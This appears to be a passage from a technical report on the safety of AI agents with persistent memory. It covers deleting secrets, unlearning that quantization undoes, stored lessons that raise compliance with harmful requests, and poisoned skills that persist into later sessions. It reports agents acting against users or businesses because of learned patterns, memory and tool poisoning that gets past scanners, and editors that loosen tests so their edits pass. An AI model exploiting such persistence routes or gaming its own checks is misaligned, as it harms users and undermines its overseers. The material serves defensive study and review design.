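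Linera's developers had Qwen2.5-7B write memories from ten long conversations containing planted secrets, then tested how many deleted secrets someone with every file and the current encryption keys could recover. After ordinary deletion, 70 of 71 secrets were recoverable. Giving each record its own key and destroying the keys of the deleted records still left 67, because the derived copies had other keys. Linera calculates the key of each derived entry from the keys of its sources, so destroying one source's key makes everything derived from it unreadable, even in old backups. With Linera, none of the 71 secrets could be recovered.

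This also destroys many entries that never contained the secret. If an entry draws on $f$ messages, and users delete a random share $p$ of all messages, the entry survives with probability

$$(1-p)^f$$

When users delete 1% of messages, an entry written from four messages has a 4% chance of being erased, and one written from 130 has a 73% chance. In the experiment, deleting 1% of messages erased 3.8% of entries when the model wrote from four messages at a time and 73.0% when it wrote from whole sessions. The model can rewrite lost entries from the remaining messages, but writing from small groups of messages avoids most of the loss and also led to better answers.

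A leftover copy is also a problem if users can retrieve it just by asking. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) deleted a secret code from a memory but left it in the memory's summary. One direct question recovered the code from Qwen2.5-7B about two thirds of the time, and never from a matching agent that had not received it. The summaries copied the records word for word, so this mainly measures how readily the model repeats its context. But when a code survived only as parts in separate records, three models reassembled it in 62% to 99% of cases.

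*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used model-written summaries. Deleting only the original records left about 20% of secrets recoverable. Rewriting, redacting or deleting the affected summaries as well reduced this to zero in tests on 50 conversation histories.

In these experiments, the researchers knew exactly what to delete, but ordinary requests, such as to forget everything medical, are vaguer. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, put 135 such requests to six memory systems. They checked whether each system had stored the information, stopped revealing it under several kinds of questioning, kept unrelated facts and could still learn similar ones. No system succeeded on more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most succeeded on none. They either left the information recoverable through simple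 questioning or deleted far more than the user had asked. *MemCut* (2026), a test with 456 secrets, reports that finding the right records is a bottleneck. According to *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026), the memory system MemPalace has no delete operation.

Deletion also conflicts with auditing. Ding and colleagues note that a log nobody can alter can't satisfy a request for erasure. One compromise is to log who deleted which entry and when, but not what it contained.

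### Removing information from weights

Unlearning means removing the influence of particular training data from a model. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the training procedure, $D$ the full data and $D_f$ the part to remove, the unlearning procedure $\mathcal{U}$ should turn the trained model $\mathcal{M}$ into one that behaves as if it had never seen $D_f$:

$$\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{M}, D_f) \approx \mathcal{A}(D \setminus D_f)$$

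In *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) want to reserve the term for this goal. Training a model to refuse a question may stop it from revealing the answer without removing the answer from its weights.

Much of what researchers call unlearning seems to suppress information without deleting it. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tried six methods on Yi-6B, a small open model. One method lowered accuracy on the data to be forgotten from 78.9% to between 66.2% and 71.0%, depending on the settings. One round of fine-tuning on the same data brought it back to about 77%. That fine-tuning could have taught the information again, but fine-tuning on unrelated data also restored performance, though more slowly, which suggests that much of the information was still there.

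When handling a long series of removal requests, some methods damaged the model's other abilities, sometimes permanently. Xu and colleagues found only one case in which the forgetting seemed permanent and the model's other knowledge survived.

Forgotten information can also return without any training. Operators often save memory by rounding each weight to one of a few values, which is called quantization. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.48, and the available values are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Both numbers round to 0.5, so the change disappears.

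*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of news articles, unlearned models kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge at full precision and about 54% after rounding to 4 bits per weight. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. Rounding to 8 bits did no harm, but rounding to 4 bits restored forgotten content even in models that had passed a check at full precision. No method combined strong forgetting, good general performance and resistance to rounding.

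Other unlearning methods withstand rounding better. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of unlearned knowledge at 8 or 4 bits, although rounding to 4 bits made the models somewhat less useful. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), rounding to 4 bits raised a score for remaining knowledge from 19.4 to 28.8 on news articles but lowered it from 30.9 to 25.5 on books. An operator who relies on unlearning therefore has to test the rounded model that users will get.

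Keeping private information out of training, or training it only into a separate adapter, is easier than removing it from the weights later. Deleting the adapter restores the original weights exactly. If the adapter contains other lessons, the operator can retrain it without the deleted records or anything derived from them, which satisfies the strict definition and is practical when training takes minutes. These precautions matter more after consolidation, because deleting the stored records may not stop the model from using what they contained.

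### How harmless experience can weaken refusals

Lessons saved from harmless tasks can change how an agent responds to harmful requests, although an edit to the store should affect only the tasks it concerns. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents with frozen weights save lessons from harmless tasks on websites and in a simulated household. They then gave the agents harmful requests, with the three most relevant lessons in the context. Lessons saved in advance raised compliance in all 21 combinations of seven models and three benchmarks.

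In a second version, the agents kept adding lessons as they worked. These are the percentages of harmful requests that they carried out on one web benchmark:

| Model | No lessons | With lessons | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

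The last column is a control in which Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. Compliance barely changed, so the increase came from the content of the lessons rather than the longer context. The lessons were mostly about how to complete a task, not when to refuse one, and retrieving more of them increased compliance further. Adding examples of refusals reduced compliance with harmful requests but made the agents refuse harmless requests more often.

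Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a larger effect with Qwen3-Coder-480B. After three rounds of saving strategies from software repairs, the model refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4%. It successfully carried out 20.6%, up from 0.6%, and neither refused nor completed the remaining quarter.

They also wrote 40 cases in which an agent's memory linked certain actions with past success. In one case, a customer service agent had learned that refunds earned good ratings, so it offered a refund to a customer who hadn't asked for one. Leading models followed such patterns against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. This shows that models are susceptible, but it doesn't measure how often the problem occurs in deployment, because the researchers designed the memories to contain these patterns. Storing experience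 in the weights instead may not solve the problem, since self-training also made every model they tested less safe.

A gate that compares each version only with the one before can miss this kind of drift. If each of 30 accepted edits lowers the refusal rate by 1% of its previous value, refusals fall from 99% to 73%. With 200 safety tests, chance typically moves the difference between two versions by one to three points over that range, so the gate could accept all 30 edits. A comparison with the original version would reveal the drop.

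### Bad entries that outlast a session

Hostile text can mislead a model that saves nothing only until the session ends. If an agent saves a false or hostile entry in its store, that entry can influence later sessions, even when the person who supplied it is no longer involved and the new request is harmless.

In a June 2026 survey of self-evolving agents, Lin and colleagues map these risks on a grid. The rows are the model, stored text, tools, the agent's own design and groups of agents, and the columns are five stages from setup to use. They rate 17 of the 25 cells as critical, with no effective defence, seven as high risk, and one as partly protected. These ratings are expert judgements, not measurements.

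They also tested Hermes, an open-source agent that writes its own skills. All 40 test attacks persisted through its learning process, and its security scanner blocked only one of 40. These figures are slightly inconsistent, but by either one the scanner gave almost no protection.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, measured how often unsafe skills cause harm later. They tested 21 combinations of agent harness and skill-writing method, all with the same model, on 25 sequences of harmful and ordinary tasks. They then cleared everything except the skills and gave each agent three ordinary tasks per sequence in a new session. All 21 combinations had saved unsafe skills. In the new session, 19 retrieved one and 15 caused harm. When they replaced the harmful tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%.

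In 12 of the 15 harmful combinations, the agent completed more of the final ordinary tasks than it did without saved skills, so an operator would not have detected the harm from success rates.

Mao and colleagues' own defence, SafeEvolve, checks skills when the agent saves them and again when it retrieves them. One model rates the risk of each new skill and marks unsafe passages, and another may delete or narrow those passages but not add text. Retrieval then favours useful, low-risk skills, and the software retires any that keep leading to harm. They compared it with other defences on one harness, OpenClaw, averaging over two skill-writing methods:

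| Defence | Harm in new session | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve's controls, using only usefulness scores | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw, a set of fixed security rules | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve, with checks to preserve usefulness | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve and SecureClaw differed in harm by one task in 150, and SafeEvolve completed far fewer ordinary tasks. SafeEvolve had a clearer advantage in avoiding unsafe skills, which it retrieved in 8.7% of tasks, compared with 24.7% for SecureClaw. That might matter over a longer deployment, but in this test fixed rules gave most of the protection with fewer ordinary tasks lost.

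Errors in a shared store can spread between agents. Ding and colleagues warn that because each agent trusts shared memory, a bad entry there can spread faster than checks on individual agents can contain it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), another survey, lists research in which memory errors spread between agents and a live experiment in which unsafe practices spread the same way. Shared tools carry a similar risk. In Shao and colleagues' tests, agents created and reused tools with possible vulnerabilities in more than 76% of cases, and failed to reject malicious outside tools nearly 93% of the time.

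### What a safety test covers

GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful web requests without lessons and 51% with them, so neither number describes GPT-4o in general. A safety result applies only to the combination of weights, store, harness, tools and numerical precision that was tested. The manifest described earlier identifies that combination, so the test report should include its hash.

A system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model. A card written before release can't cover a store that an operator fills afterwards. The operator should check the card for the exact model version, system prompt and tools used in the tests, and for whether the model had a memory. They should treat any difference from their own system as untested.

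Legal rules may depend on whether the provider planned a change. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider defined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. A provider that expects frequent edits to the store therefore has good reason to document in advance which kinds it will allow and within what limits.

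### A review procedure

The amount of review should depend on what a change could affect. For the log agent, a reasonable division would be:

| Change | Who approves it | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| A corrected fact, such as a field name | The automatic gate, with a sample for human review | Tasks that depend on the fact |
| A new rule or skill | The agent's owner | Tasks that load it, similar tasks and a fixed set of safety tests |
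| A new tool or wider permissions | The owner and a security reviewer | All safety tests |
| New weights, a new adapter or lower precision | The owner and a security reviewer | All safety tests, with the current store |
| A change to the tests or the gate | Someone who neither proposed it nor benefits from it | Old and new tests on both the old and new versions |

Each change then goes through the same steps:

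1. **Restrict who can write.** The agent that does the tasks may propose an entry but can't save it directly. As Ding and colleagues suggest, a source can be reliable for one purpose and not another. A log is good evidence of a field's name, but instructions that appear inside a log should never become rules. A summary should have no more authority than its sources.
2. **Record where the change came from.** The record includes the proposer, the evidence, everything in the model's context when it wrote the entry, and the version of that model.
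3. **Test for safety as well as usefulness.** *SafeEvolve* (2026), a different system with the same name as Mao and colleagues', accepts or rejects skill edits according to the agent's score under attack. The tests should include harmless requests too, since an agent that refuses everything would pass a test of refusals alone.
4. **Approve changes to the tests separately.** An editor that can loosen a test can get any edit through, so the software should reject a proposal that changes both a skill and the test that guards it.
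5. **Release in stages.** The new version first runs beside the old one on real logs without sending its reports. It then handles a small share of the reports before taking over the rest.
6. **Practise the rollback.** Before release, an engineer restores the previous version in a test copy, checks everything that depends on the change, and confirms that the system doesn't send any report twice.
7. **Retest on a schedule.** A hosted model can change without notice, and small losses can add up. Every few months, the operator should run all the safety tests on the current version with its full store and compare the results with those of the first approved version. If refusals have fallen and no single edit explains it, the operator can remove recent edits in groups until the refusals return.
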